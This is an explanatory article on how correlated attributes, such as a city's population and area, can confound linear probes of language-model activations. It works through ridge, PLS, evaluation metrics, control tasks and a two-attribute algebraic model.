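# Confounding in linear probes for correlated numerical attributes, such as a city's population and area

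## Linear probes and the numbers attached to cities

A linear probe is a small regression or classifier trained on a language model's internal activations to predict some property of the text the model is processing. Training the probe does not change the language model. In *Probing Classifiers*, Belinkov (2021) reviewed the method for linguistic properties. The method also applies to quantities, such as a city's population or a person's birth year. If a probe for population predicts well for cities outside its training data, researchers usually conclude that the model represents population.

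That conclusion can be wrong because a city's attributes are often correlated. Populous cities tend to cover more area, so a probe trained to predict population can score well by using whatever information the activations contain about area. This problem is usually called confounding. Understanding how it arises requires knowing what a probe takes as input, how it makes a prediction, and what a good score means.

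### From a question to a vector

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer produces a list of several thousand numbers for every token, called the token's *hidden state* at that layer. In Llama 2, a family of open models from Meta that many probing studies use, the list has 4,096 numbers in the smallest version and 8,192 in the largest.

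To probe a model on the prompt "What is the population of Sapporo?", a researcher runs the model on it once and saves the hidden state at a chosen layer and token. The choice of token matters because most names span several. *World Properties without World Models* (Barenholtz, 2026) reports that the tokenizer of Pythia, a family of open research models, split 97% of a large set of names into more than one token, with a median of three. A hidden state in these models can draw only on its own token and the ones before it, so the last token of the name is the first position where the whole name is available. *Monotonic Representation of Numeric Properties in Language Models* (Heinzerling and Inui, 2024) uses the hidden state at that position. *Interpreting Multi-Attribute Confounding through Numerical Attributes in Large Language Models* (Takagi, Minegishi and colleagues, 2025) uses the final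 token of the input and runs each test twice, once with the full question and once with the bare name. In the full question, "population" comes before "Sapporo", so the hidden state can already reflect what the question is about, which is not possible with the bare name.

The experimenter also chooses which layer to probe. Heinzerling and Inui chose theirs on a separate development set, which avoids the inflated score they would get by trying every layer on the test cities and keeping the best.

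Repeating this for n cities gives a table X with n rows and d columns, one row per city and one column per number in the hidden state. A list y holds each city's value for the *target attribute*, here population. Researchers have to choose which values to use. Heinzerling and Inui used the figure the model gave when asked, so their probe predicts the model's answer, right or wrong. Takagi and colleagues compared their probe's predictions with the true values. These two targets differ when the model gets a city's population wrong.

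### Fitting the probe

The prediction for one city has a simple form:

ŷ = x · w + b

Here x is the city's hidden state, w is a list of d weights and b is a constant. The probe multiplies each number in the hidden state by its weight, sums the products and adds b. Least squares, ridge regression and partial least squares all produce a formula of this form, but they calculate w differently.

*Least squares* chooses w and b to minimize the sum of squared errors over the training cities, Σ(yᵢ − xᵢ · w − b)². This works well when there are far more cities than weights, but in probing there are usually more weights than cities. Heinzerling and Inui had 1,000 entities per attribute, and a hidden state in the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 has 5,120 dimensions. A thousand equations in more than five thousand unknowns will almost always have infinitely many exact solutions, even if the populations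 are shuffled among the cities at random. A perfect fit on the training cities is therefore uninformative, and plain least squares gives no good reason to prefer one perfect solution over another.

An example from neuroscience shows how severe overfitting can be. *SpikeProphecy* (2026), a benchmark for forecasting the activity of brain cells, includes a linear model with about 7,000 input features and almost no safeguard against overfitting. Its predictions had a correlation of 1.000 with the training data and −0.015 with new data.

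*Ridge regression* adds a charge for large weights. With X and y centred on their averages, so that b drops out, it minimises

‖y − Xw‖² + λ‖w‖²

and the solution is

w = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹Xᵀy

where I is the identity matrix and λ sets the size of the charge. With more dimensions than cities, XᵀX has no inverse. Adding λ along its diagonal gives it one, so the infinitely many solutions shrink to a single one with modest weights. Setting λ too low brings the overfitting back, and setting it too high pushes every prediction towards the average city. Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, whose probes predicted coordinates and dates, tuned λ by leave-one-out cross-validation: predict each training item from a fit to all the others, and keep the λ with the smallest error. Barenholtz did much the same, with up to 29 candidate values between 0.01 and 100,000. Ridge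 also makes a classifier if y codes categories as zeros and ones, which is how *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) predicted the base form and grammatical inflection of words.

*Partial least squares* (PLS) deals with the surplus of dimensions by compressing first. It looks for a small number k of directions in the space of hidden states along which cities covary most strongly with the target, and then regresses on the city's position along those directions alone:

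Z = XW, ŷ = ZC

X and y are again centred. W, which has d rows and k columns, compresses the hidden states, and C holds k coefficients. Multiplying W by C gives a single list of d weights, so PLS is still a linear probe. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions in which hidden states vary most, regardless of the target. PLS uses the target from the start, so it needs fewer components. Heinzerling and Inui found directions of this kind for six numeric attributes, and seven PLS components were enough to predict birth years closely.

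Nothing in ridge or PLS makes a probe find population rather than something correlated with it. Ridge penalizes large weights, and PLS favors directions that covary with the target, whatever the source of that covariance.

### Scoring on held-out cities

Because a probe can memorise its training cities, it has to be tested on other cities. Liétard, Abdou and Søgaard (2021) ran an early version of this test in *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?*. They took 3,527 cities of at least 100,000 people, trained probes to predict population on 80% of them and tested on the rest. They repeated this ten times with the populations shuffled, to measure how well a probe does when there is no relationship to learn. Depending on the language model, the linear probe's squared error was 40% to 63% lower than with shuffled populations.

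A random split is a fairly lenient test, since a test city may have close neighbours in the training set. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *GenAI Models Capture Urban Science but Oversimplify Complexity*, held out whole spatial blocks instead. They probed the hidden states that city names produced in Qwen2.5-VL-72B, an open model from Alibaba, and obtained an R² of 0.894 for population, 0.821 for economic output and 0.379 for road length.

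*R²*, the coefficient of determination, compares the probe's squared errors with those of somebody who gives the average for every city:

R² = 1 − Σ(yᵢ − ŷᵢ)² / Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)²

where ȳ is the average of y. Perfect predictions score 1 and constant guessing at the average scores 0. On held-out cities R² can also fall below zero, when the probe does worse than the constant guess. It tends to grow with the number of features the probe has to work with, as Barenholtz points out. He therefore compressed representations of different widths to the same 300 dimensions as an extra comparison.

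*Spearman rank correlation* asks only about order. It replaces each value by its rank, from smallest city to largest, and takes the ordinary correlation of the ranks:

ρ = Cov(R(ŷ), R(y)) / (σ(R(ŷ)) · σ(R(y)))

with R for the ranks, Cov for covariance and σ for standard deviation. It runs from −1, for exactly reversed order, to 1. The two scores can disagree sharply. A probe that puts every city in the right order but makes each a hundred times too large has a Spearman correlation of 1 and a terrible R².

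For population and area, the choice of scale matters nearly as much as the choice of score. Zhang and colleagues put the spread of populations among Chinese cities at 3.86 orders of magnitude, a factor of roughly 7,000 between the largest and the smallest. With a spread that wide, a few very large cities dominate the squared error on raw populations. Liétard and colleagues give Shanghai 27 million people and Worcester 101,000. Missing Shanghai's population by 10% adds about 700 times as much squared error as predicting zero for Worcester. Taking logarithms fixes this, because a 10% overestimate then adds the same error for either city. Logarithms also suit a linear method, because urban quantities such as road length grow roughly as a power of population, and a power law becomes a straight line when both axes are logarithmic. A rank-based score such as Spearman correlation also avoids the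 problem, and it is the same with or without logarithms.

Another reason to use logs may be that the models themselves represent numbers roughly logarithmically. In *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say*, Yuchi, Du and Eisner (2026) trained probes to predict the base-2 logarithm of a written number from its hidden states. In Mistral-7B, another open model, the probes recovered the numbers with a median relative error of about 2.3% on artificial text, but 19% on scientific papers. In *Number Representations in LLMs*, AlQuabeh, Bojkovic and colleagues (2025) reported that hidden states space numbers in a compressed, roughly logarithmic way, though the compression appeared under PCA and not under PLS, and its strength differed considerably between models. Both studies examined numbers written in the text, so their findings may not apply to a city's population when the prompt doesn't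 state it.

### How strongly the attributes go together

The *natural correlation* between two attributes is their correlation in the real data, with no language model involved. Takagi and colleagues computed it for pairs of attributes in Wikidata, the public database that also supplied their training sets. The table gives the pairs that matter most for cities and the three pairs of dates for people.

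| Pair of attributes | Spearman correlation | Entities |
|---|---|---|
| Area and population | 0.574 | 9,722 |
| Population and latitude | −0.286 | 9,997 |
| Area and latitude | −0.263 | 10,196 |
| Population and longitude | 0.230 | 9,997 |
| Area and elevation | 0.127 | 5,643 |
| Elevation and population | −0.093 | 5,587 |
| Birth year and start of career | 0.980 | 8,094 |
| Birth year and death year | 0.964 | 12,578 |
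| Death year and start of career | 0.849 | 3,936 |

The places in the study are geographical entities in general, and one of the example prompts asks about Texas, so the correlation for cities alone could well be different. The negative sign for latitude may reflect which small northern places have a Wikidata entry as much as where people live. Each row also uses its own sample. The last three rows could not even come from a single group of people. If birth year correlates at 0.980 with start of career and at 0.964 with death year, the correlation between start of career and death year has to be at least 0.89, but the table has 0.849. Takagi and colleagues therefore assembled smaller sets for their tests of the probes, with 777 places and 402 people, in which every entity has all the attributes.

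Still, a linear probe can predict a city's population with a rank correlation of 0.574 from a vector that holds only the city's area. The probe can only rescale and shift the area, and a positive scaling keeps the cities in the same order, so its predictions have the same rank correlation with population as area does. Squaring 0.574 gives 0.33, so the ranking by area accounts for about a third of the variation in the ranking by population. A vector holding only elevation would be nearly useless for predicting population. The dates are hardly distinguishable, since a vector holding only birth years would rank people by career start with a correlation of 0.98.

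In statistics, a confounder is strictly a common cause of two variables, which makes them correlate even though neither causes the other. Work on probes uses the word more loosely. Takagi and colleagues apply it to any *correlated attribute* that can stand in for the target, whether or not it is a common cause. This looser sense is the useful one for cities, because the probe's score is the same whether a large territory leaves room for more people, a growing city annexes its suburbs, or an administrative boundary determines both figures.

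## What a successful population probe could be reading

The usual argument from a good score to a claim about the model has four steps:

1. The probe predicts population well for cities outside its training data.
2. Population is therefore linearly available in the hidden states.
3. The model therefore encodes population.
4. The model therefore uses that information when it answers questions about population.

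A fair test on held-out cities establishes step 1. Whether step 2 follows depends on what "linearly available" means. If it means only that some weighted sum of the numbers in the hidden state rises and falls with population across cities like these, step 2 follows because it restates step 1. Researchers often also mean that the sum would track population even in a city with a large area and a small population, or the reverse. Testing on held-out cities from the same pool as the training cities can't establish that, because area and population are correlated in both sets.

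Step 3 requires the stronger claim, so it doesn't follow when area could have produced the score. Step 4 can fail even if step 3 is true, since later layers may not use a quantity that an earlier layer carries. Correct answers from the model don't make the argument valid either. They show that the model has the population at some point, but the probed layer might carry only the city's identity and area, with the population appearing a few layers later.

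### Four explanations of a good score

Comparing Manila with Altamira, a municipality in the Brazilian Amazon, helps to distinguish the possible explanations. Manila had about 1.85 million people at the 2020 census, on roughly 43 square kilometres. Altamira had about 126,000 at the 2022 census, on roughly 160,000 square kilometres. Manila therefore has about 15 times Altamira's population on about 1/3,700 of the land.

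If the hidden states encode only area, the probe has to estimate population from area. Its estimate rises with area, so it puts Altamira far above Manila, even though Manila has more people. Few places have such mismatched areas and populations, so the probe can still reach a rank correlation of 0.574, the correlation between area and population, but a much higher score counts against this explanation. Heinzerling and Inui report an R² of at least 0.79 for population in the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2. Area alone could reach that only if its correlation with population were about 0.89 in their sample of well-known places.

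The hidden states might instead hold population and area along separate directions, which is what a researcher hopes for. The probe can then put all its weight on the population direction and get both Manila and Altamira about right, but it can also put some weight on area. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, proved that a classifier can do this even in a setting designed to prevent it. The classifier predicts a yes-or-no property whose features sit in separate coordinates and are enough for perfect accuracy. If a correlated property also separates the training examples nearest the boundary, a classifier trained to maximize its margin still gives that property weight. The proof doesn't cover regressions, but a population probe can pick up weight on area too, and its estimate would then be too low for Manila and too high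 for Altamira.

The probe could also be reading a *shared magnitude direction*, a single direction that represents "large" or "small" for any attribute. Takagi and colleagues start from a similar hypothesis. In this case, the probe's output would depend on the prompt. If the prompt is a question such as "What is the population of Manila?", the city's position on the direction might reflect its population, and the probe would be right about both Manila and Altamira. The same probe would then assign Altamira an enormous "population" if the question were about area. If the prompt is only the city's name, the position might reflect a blend of the two attributes. Altamira's area is 3.6 orders of magnitude larger than Manila's, while Manila's population is only 1.2 orders of magnitude larger than Altamira's, so an even blend would still put Altamira first unless areas vary about three times as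 widely as populations on a logarithmic scale.

A direction that blends population and area can still predict population very well. If the logarithms of population and area have a correlation of 0.574, and the direction weights them equally in units of their standard deviations, its correlation with population is √((1 + 0.574)/2), or 0.89. That gives an R² of 0.79 for population and the same for area. The match with Heinzerling and Inui's 0.79 is a coincidence, because 0.574 is a rank correlation from a different sample. Still, the example shows that an R² at that level isn't enough to distinguish a population direction from an equal mixture of population and area.

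Finally, the hidden states might hold something else that correlates with population, such as fame or country. Manila is a famous capital and Altamira is little known outside Brazil, so a probe reading fame would correctly rank Manila as more populous without any information about population or area. A probe reading country would give Manila roughly the average population of the Philippine places in its training data, and Altamira the average of the Brazilian ones. These associations can be quite indirect. Barenholtz found that, in word vectors that ignore context, the similarity between a place's name and certain common words correlates with latitude or longitude at up to 0.45, although none of the words gives a coordinate.

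A similar problem affects probes meant to detect whether a model recognises a prompt as a test. Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, found that surface form alone largely separated the test prompts from the ordinary ones. A direction that carried no information about testing still reproduced a substantial part of each published score.

### A model that has read only a gazetteer

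Suppose a language model is trained only on a gazetteer that lists places and their areas but no populations. A researcher runs the model on city names, saves the hidden states and trains a probe on them to predict census populations. The probe finds the direction for area and learns from the census labels how to convert square kilometres into people. It ranks held-out cities by population with a correlation of about 0.57, well above chance. The four-step argument would then imply that the model encodes population, even though the only population figures used in training were the researcher's labels for the probe.

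One might reply that the gazetteer model does contain information about population, because area is informative about it. In the technical sense this is right. The *mutual information* between two variables is

I(X; Y) = H(X) − H(X | Y)

where H(X) is the uncertainty about X and H(X | Y) is the uncertainty that remains once Y is known. For population and area it is above zero. But by that standard the gazetteer model also encodes road length, the number of post offices and everything else that grows with area. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, gives the example of a map of Toronto. The map carries information about the type of ink available at the factory that printed it, but it doesn't represent the ink, because nothing that its user does with it relates to the ink.

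Places like Manila make the gazetteer model detectable because real cities differ in density. If every city had the same density, the logarithm of population would equal the logarithm of area plus a constant. A model trained only on areas and a model trained only on populations would then produce the same probe scores on any sample of real cities, however large, so no statistical method could tell them apart.

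Only a counterfactual in which a city's population changes while its boundaries stay fixed could show whether the probe reads population or area. If the prompt states that half of Manila's residents have left, the probe's output should fall if it reads population but not if it reads area. Similarly, under Kumar and colleagues' definition, a feature is derived from a concept only if changing the concept, and the input along with it, changes the feature. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) also recommends using counterfactual data, such as an image in which a cat replaces a dog, to make probes more causally relevant.

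The dates in people's lives are almost perfectly correlated. The correlation between birth year and start of career is 0.98, so only about 4% of the variation in one ranking is independent of the other. Any evidence that a model separates the two has to come from the few people who started unusually early or late.

### Decodable, encoded and used

Population is *decodable* if a probe of a chosen kind can predict it from the hidden states. It is *encoded*, in the sense step 3 requires, if the hidden states vary with population itself, so that two cities alike in area, fame and country but different in population get different readings. It is *used* if changing the part of the hidden state that varies with population changes the model's answers to match. Heinzerling and Inui instead use "encoded" as shorthand for "easily extracted", which is closer to "decodable" here.

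Decodability is a weak claim on its own. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, showed how weak, using BERT, an early language model from Google. Let S be a sentence, T a grammatical property and f the model. Processing a sentence can't add information about the property:

I(T; f(S)) ≤ I(T; S)

If different sentences always produce different hidden states, which is nearly certain when the hidden states are long vectors of real numbers, one can in principle recover the sentence from its hidden states. The hidden states then contain as much information as the sentence, so one could extract from them anything one could extract from the sentence.

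The name "Manila" normally refers to one city with one population. A sufficiently powerful probe with a full table of populations could work out the name from the hidden state and look up the answer. It could do the same with an untrained network, provided that different names produced different vectors, so its success would not be evidence of what the model had learned.

So the useful question is how easily a probe can extract population. One way to require that extraction be easy is to limit the probe to a linear formula and a thousand training cities, though Pimentel and colleagues knew of no attempt to define ease of extraction rigorously. They also argue for using the best-performing probe, however complex, because it gives the tightest estimate of the information present. Neither choice deals with confounding. If area is easy to extract, a simple probe may predict population from it,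 and a complex probe can use area at least as well.

Showing that the model uses the information requires different evidence. Belinkov describes an experiment in which he, Ravichander and Hovy trained models on data where a linguistic property had the same value in every example, so it could not help with the task. Probes could still learn to predict the property from the models' hidden states. He also reports that Elazar and colleagues removed properties such as parts of speech from hidden states and found that removing a property with a high probe score did not necessarily reduce performance much. *Naturalistic Causal Probing for Morpho-Syntax* (2022) separates correlational probes, which test whether a property is present, from causal probes, which test how a model uses it. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* recommends treating probe results only as hypotheses about causes.

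Philosophers have asked what more it would take to call a hidden state a representation. Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, proposed three criteria: the hidden states carry information about the property, the system uses that information to perform its task, and the states can in principle misrepresent the property. Harding presents these as building blocks for a theory, not as necessary and sufficient conditions. Yetman's conditions overlap with the first two, but he also requires the information to support robust behavior, which persists when circumstances change slightly.

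The gazetteer model meets only the information criterion. It fails on misrepresentation because the hidden state encodes Manila's area correctly, and the probe's estimate of the population is far too low only because of how the probe converts area into population. If the hidden state did represent population and put Manila's too low, the model would tend to give too low a number when asked for it.

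### Control tasks and selectivity

The best-known check on probes addresses a different worry, that a probe may have learned the task by itself. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) studied probes that label each word in a sentence with one of 45 parts of speech. Their *control task* gives each word in the vocabulary a random label that stays the same wherever the word occurs, so "dog" might always get label 17. The labels have no linguistic pattern, so a probe can succeed only by recognising words and memorising their labels. *Selectivity* is accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

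On hidden states from ELMo, another early language model, a linear probe reached 97.2% accuracy on the real task and 71.2% on the control, a selectivity of 26.0. A small neural network did about as well on the real task, at 97.3%, but it also reached 92.8% on the control. Its selectivity was only 4.5, so it could have achieved its real-task accuracy largely by memorising. Pimentel and colleagues object that memorisation is a legitimate part of knowing a language, so probes shouldn't be penalised for it.

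The equivalent for cities is to shuffle the populations. Liétard and colleagues did this, and so did Heinzerling and Inui, who found no predictive directions with shuffled labels or with random vectors in place of hidden states. These controls are less informative here than they were for Hewitt and Liang, whose test sentences contained many words from the training set, so a probe could score well by memorising labels. Memorising shuffled populations doesn't help a probe predict the value for a city it has never seen. The control score should therefore be close to zero for any probe, which makes selectivity nearly equal to the held-out score.

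Shuffled-label controls also miss confounding by area. In the gazetteer model, the probe reads only area but scores about 0.57 with real populations. After shuffling, Altamira may have Manila's population and Manila a village's, so area no longer predicts the labels and the score falls to around zero. The probe therefore passes with a selectivity of about 0.57. This happens because random labels break the link between population and area as well as the link between population and the hidden states. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, takes high selectivity to indicate that the representation genuinely encodes the target property, but that is too strong for correlated attributes.

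A suitable control would leave area's link with population intact. Pimentel and colleagues' *control functions* do this in principle. They compare the information in the full hidden state R with the information left after a function c has discarded part of it:

gain = I(T; R) − I(T; c(R))

"Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure" measures how much information about a property is lost when a control function c is applied to a representation, and calls this difference the gain. In the paper's experiments, c discards the context of a word. If c instead kept only the city's area, the gain would be the information about population beyond what area provides. This comparison is useful only with a limited probe, because an unrestricted one could identify the city by name and map that name to its population.

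Shuffling within groups is more practical. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses this control for probes that predict whether patching in a hidden state from a chain of reasoning will succeed. Success is more common early in the chain, so a probe could score well by reading position. The control shuffles labels only among hidden states at the same position, which keeps the link between position and success but removes any other link between the hidden states and success. All 50 probes in the main analysis beat the control, by an average of 0.284 in one model and 0.263 in the other, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1.

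For cities, one would group places into narrow bands of similar area and shuffle populations within each band. A probe that relied only on area would do about as well on the shuffled populations as on the real ones, so its selectivity would be roughly zero. A probe that relied on fame would still show positive selectivity, because shuffling breaks the link between fame and population within each band. Detecting that reliance would require matching the cities in each band on fame as well.

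## How a probe trained on population comes to weight area

The weight a population probe gives to area depends on how the hidden state represents the two attributes and how the researcher fits the probe. A model with two attributes and two dimensions shows both effects and is small enough to solve by hand. Its results are derived from assumptions, not measured in Llama or any other language model.

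### The two-attribute model

Let p be a city's population and a its area, both as logarithms and both standardised, which means rescaled across cities to have mean 0 and variance 1. Their correlation is r. Because both variances are 1, r is also their covariance. Suppose the hidden state has two coordinates, each holding one attribute plus noise:

h₁ = p + e

h₂ = a + f

The noise terms e and f have variances s and t, and are independent of each other and of the attributes. Noise here means anything in the coordinate other than the attribute, such as an effect of the prompt's wording or a mistake in what the model learned. The size of s therefore depends partly on the target. If the model learned the wrong population for a city, the error counts as noise when the target is the census figure, but not when the target is the model's own answer.

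The probe predicts ŷ = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂, and least squares picks the two weights that minimise the average of (p − ŷ)². Setting the derivative with respect to each weight to zero gives

(1 + s)w₁ + r·w₂ = 1

r·w₁ + (1 + t)w₂ = r

The numbers on the left are the variances and the covariance of the two coordinates. Those on the right are each coordinate's covariance with population. The solution is

w₁ = (1 + t − r²)/D, w₂ = rs/D, with D = (1 + s)(1 + t) − r²

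Dividing one weight by the other removes D and leaves the ratio of area to population:

w₂/w₁ = rs/(1 + t − r²)

The score is R² = w₁ + r·w₂.

The numerator of the ratio is r times s, so area gets weight only if it correlates with population and the population coordinate is noisy. Without that noise (s = 0), a least-squares probe gives area no weight, however strong the correlation is. Noise in the area coordinate lowers the ratio, because t makes the denominator larger.

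### Noise in the population coordinate

The table uses r = 0.574, the rank correlation between area and population in Wikidata, as if it were an ordinary correlation between their logarithms.

| Noise s in population | Noise t in area | Weight on population | Weight on area | Ratio | R², population coordinate alone | R², both coordinates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
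| 0.25 | 0 | 0.73 | 0.16 | 0.21 | 0.80 | 0.82 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.34 | 0.86 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.46 | 0.16 | 0.34 | 0.50 | 0.54 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.14 | 0.49 | 3.42 | 0.20 | 0.43 |
| Population absent | 0 | 0.00 | 0.57 | – | 0.00 | 0.33 |

At s = 1 and t = 0, noise makes up half the variance of the population coordinate, while the area coordinate is exact. The probe then gives area 0.86 times the weight of population, which raises R² from 0.50 to 0.60. So training for accuracy favours a probe that gives weight to area. The formulas assume unlimited cities, so the gain isn't due to overfitting. The last row is the gazetteer model from the previous section.

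The probe with the better score does worse on cities whose area and population don't match. A dense city like Manila might be one standard deviation above average in population and one below in area, and a sprawling city might have the opposite values. A probe on the population coordinate alone would put them at 0.5 and −0.5 on average. The more accurate probe puts them at 0.06 and −0.06, which are nearly the same. Such cities are uncommon enough that the added error on them is smaller than the reduction in error on other cities.

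The output of this probe also correlates more strongly with area than population does. When the area coordinate is exact, least squares gives the output a covariance with area of exactly r, or 0.574. But the output varies less than population, with a standard deviation of √0.60, or 0.77, so its correlation with area is 0.574/0.77, or 0.74. Its correlation with population is only slightly higher, at 0.77. The noisy population coordinate alone has a correlation with area of only 0.41.

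For dates, much less noise has the same effect. Let p be birth year and let a be the year a career starts, with r = 0.98. If the birth-year coordinate has a noise variance of 0.1 and the career coordinate is exact, a probe trained on birth years would weight the career coordinate 2.47 times as heavily as the birth-year coordinate. Its R² would be 0.97, compared with 0.91 using the birth-year coordinate alone.

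Choosing a layer by its R² can make the problem worse. Suppose one layer has s = 1 and an exact area coordinate, which gives an R² of 0.60. Another layer has a less noisy population signal, with s = 0.8, but no information about area, so its R² is 1/1.8, or 0.56. A researcher who picks the layer with the higher R² will get the noisier population signal.

Statisticians know this arithmetic from studying measurement error. In *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think*, Westfall and Yarkoni (2016) simulated 120 summer days on which hot weather raised both ice cream sales and deaths in swimming pools. Sales and deaths had a correlation of 0.49, and controlling for the recorded temperature correctly reduced it to −0.02. They then controlled instead for people's ratings of how hot it felt. Temperature accounted for 40% of the variance in these ratings, and a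 correlation of 0.33 remained. Ice cream sales wrongly came out as a significant predictor of deaths in 92% of 10,000 repetitions. The ratings correspond to the noisy population coordinate, and ice cream sales correspond to area.

Training on more cities would not correct the weights, because those in the table are the ones the probe converges to with unlimited data. Westfall and Yarkoni found that false conclusions become more frequent as samples grow, since a larger sample makes it easier to detect the weight that noise has shifted to the wrong variable.

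### Partial least squares with one component

A PLS probe can pick up area even when both coordinates are exact. As *The Degrees of Freedom of Partial Least Squares Regression* (2010) sets out, the first component is the combination of inputs with the largest squared covariance with the target. For weights of a fixed total length, that combination weights each coordinate by its own covariance with population. Population's coordinate has a covariance of 1 and area's has r, so the direction is

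(1, r)

Neither s nor t appears in it. Unlike the least-squares solution, the first component doesn't account for what one coordinate adds to the other. Because area covaries with population, the area coordinate gets weight even if the other coordinate already gives population perfectly.

Without noise, the city's score on this component is z = p + ra. Its variance is 1 + 3r², its covariance with population is 1 + r², and its covariance with area is 2r. The correlations are therefore

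corr(z, p) = (1 + r²)/√(1 + 3r²) = 0.94

corr(z, a) = 2r/√(1 + 3r²) = 0.81

In this example, the hidden state stores population and area in separate coordinates, which correlate at 0.57, as population and area do in the world. But the probe's population reading correlates with area at 0.81. The probe alone can therefore exaggerate a correlation, which matters when interpreting the exaggerated correlations that Takagi and colleagues report.

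The mixing gets worse if the hidden state holds area on a larger scale. Suppose the second coordinate is 2a instead of a. Least squares isn't affected, since it can still put all its weight on the first coordinate. For one-component PLS, the doubling enters twice, once in the covariance and once in the coordinate itself, so the score becomes p + 4ra. This score correlates at 0.96 with area and 0.78 with population. The probe therefore tracks area more closely than population, even though it was trained only on population labels and the first coordinate gives population exactly. Rescaling every coordinate to the same variance before fitting would remove the effect of the doubling, but not the mixing that occurs at equal scales.

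The same direction appears when researchers subtract group averages. To find a direction for a yes-or-no property, they often subtract the average hidden state of the "no" examples from that of the "yes" examples. *Continuum directions for supervised dimension reduction* (2016) notes that PLS corresponds to this difference of means when the target has two classes, while least squares corresponds to linear discriminant analysis, a standard classifier. If a researcher splits cities into more and less populous groups, the more populous group will also have a larger average area. When average area rises linearly with population, the difference between the two group averages points along (1, r).

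### Adding components

A second component fixes the noise-free example completely. *Relation between PLS and OLS regression in terms of the eigenvalue distribution* (2023) explains why. Let Σ be the covariance matrix of the coordinates and c the list of their covariances with the target. PLS with k components can use only weight vectors built from c, Σc and so on up to Σᵏ⁻¹c, and within that set it finds the one closest to the least-squares answer. Here c is (1, r) and Σc is (1 + r², 2r). Twice c minus Σc is

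(1 − r², 0)

which has no area in it. Two components are therefore enough to read population alone.

Adding components doesn't always reduce the relative weight on area, though. With s = 1 and t = 0, a probe with one component gives area 0.57 times the weight of population. Adding the second gives the least-squares solution, where the ratio is 0.86. Extra components remove the mixing caused by stopping early, but they also introduce the mixing that reduces error when population is noisy.

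PLS reaches the least-squares solution in at most as many steps as Σ has distinct eigenvalues, which are the variances along its principal directions. The two-attribute model has two eigenvalues. A sample of 1,000 cities in 5,120 dimensions can have up to 999 distinct nonzero ones, and taking that many steps would bring back the overfitting of plain least squares. Heinzerling and Inui found that two to six components usually gave 95% of the best R² for a numeric attribute, and two or three gave 80%. Stopping there makes sense for prediction, but the probe's weights may still differ from those that would separate population from area, and R² doesn't measure the difference.

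### The ridge penalty

Ridge regression reaches the same mixed direction more gradually. Write L for the penalty per training city, which is the λ of the earlier formula divided by the number of cities. Ridge adds L to each variance on the diagonal of Σ, just as extra noise would, so s becomes s + L and t becomes t + L in the formula for the weights:

w₂/w₁ = r(s + L)/(1 + t + L − r²)

With exact coordinates and no penalty, the ratio is zero. As L grows, the ratio approaches r, so the direction of the weights approaches (1, r), the direction of one-component PLS. The next table compares the probes on these exact coordinates.

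| Probe, with s = t = 0 | Ratio of area to population | Correlation of output with population | Correlation of output with area |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least squares | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.57 |
| Ridge, L = 0.1 | 0.07 | 1.00 | 0.62 |
| Ridge, L = 1 | 0.34 | 0.97 | 0.75 |
| PLS, one component | 0.57 | 0.94 | 0.81 |
| PLS, two components | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.57 |

The penalty has this effect because it shrinks some combinations of the coordinates more than others. Population and area can be rewritten as overall size, (p + a)/√2, and something close to density, (p − a)/√2. Size has variance 1 + r, or 1.57, and density has variance 1 − r, or 0.43. Ridge multiplies the contribution of a direction with variance v by v/(v + L), so at L = 1 it keeps 61% of the size part and 30% of the density part. The reading therefore drifts towards overall size, because it loses more of the density part, which distinguishes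 a city with many people from one that only covers a large area.

The more strongly two attributes are correlated, the less their difference varies, and the more a penalty shrinks it. For birth year and start of career, with r = 0.98, the difference has a variance of 0.02. A penalty of L = 0.1 keeps 95% of what the two dates have in common and 17% of what separates them. The birth-year probe then gives start of career 0.70 times the weight of birth year, even when the model stores both dates exactly.

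A penalty can also reduce the weight on area. When population is noisy enough for the ratio to exceed r, ridge lowers the ratio. At s = 1 and t = 0, the ratio falls from 0.86 without a penalty to 0.69 at L = 1. Regularisation moves the probe towards (1, r) from whichever side the probe starts on, so it does not always cause confounding.

### Reading out and writing in

A coordinate can have a large weight in a fitted probe even if the model doesn't store population there. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013) showed this for recordings of brain activity in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, and their argument applies to any linear probe.

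In the simplest example, one measurement channel records a signal of interest plus a disturbance such as the heartbeat, and another records only the disturbance. Subtracting the second channel from the first recovers the signal perfectly, so the best weights are (1, −1), and half of the total weight goes to a channel that contains none of the signal. In another example, two conditions differ only in channel 1, yet the best classifier gives channel 2 twice the weight of channel 1. Using both channels raises the correlation with the condition from 0.83 to 0.92, because channel 2 helps cancel noise that the channels share.

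The weights say how to read a quantity out. To find out how the quantity is written in, one needs a model that runs the other way and predicts each channel from the quantity. Haufe and colleagues call its coefficients an activation *pattern*, and they proved that one can calculate the pattern from the weights:

A = ΣₓWΣŝ⁻¹

Here W holds the weights, Σₓ is the covariance matrix of the channels, and Σŝ is the covariance matrix of the probe's outputs. For a single probe, the pattern is proportional to each channel's covariance with the output.

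Haufe and colleagues tested the formula on 100 simulated datasets with 64 channels, where they knew the true pattern. Patterns recovered from logistic classifiers correlated with the true pattern at 0.96 to 0.99. The classifiers' raw weights correlated with it at 0.44 without a penalty, and at 0.65 or 0.76 with one, depending on the type of penalty. Penalties made the weights look more like the pattern here, but the researchers warn against relying on that, because constraining the weights doesn't constrain the pattern in the same way.

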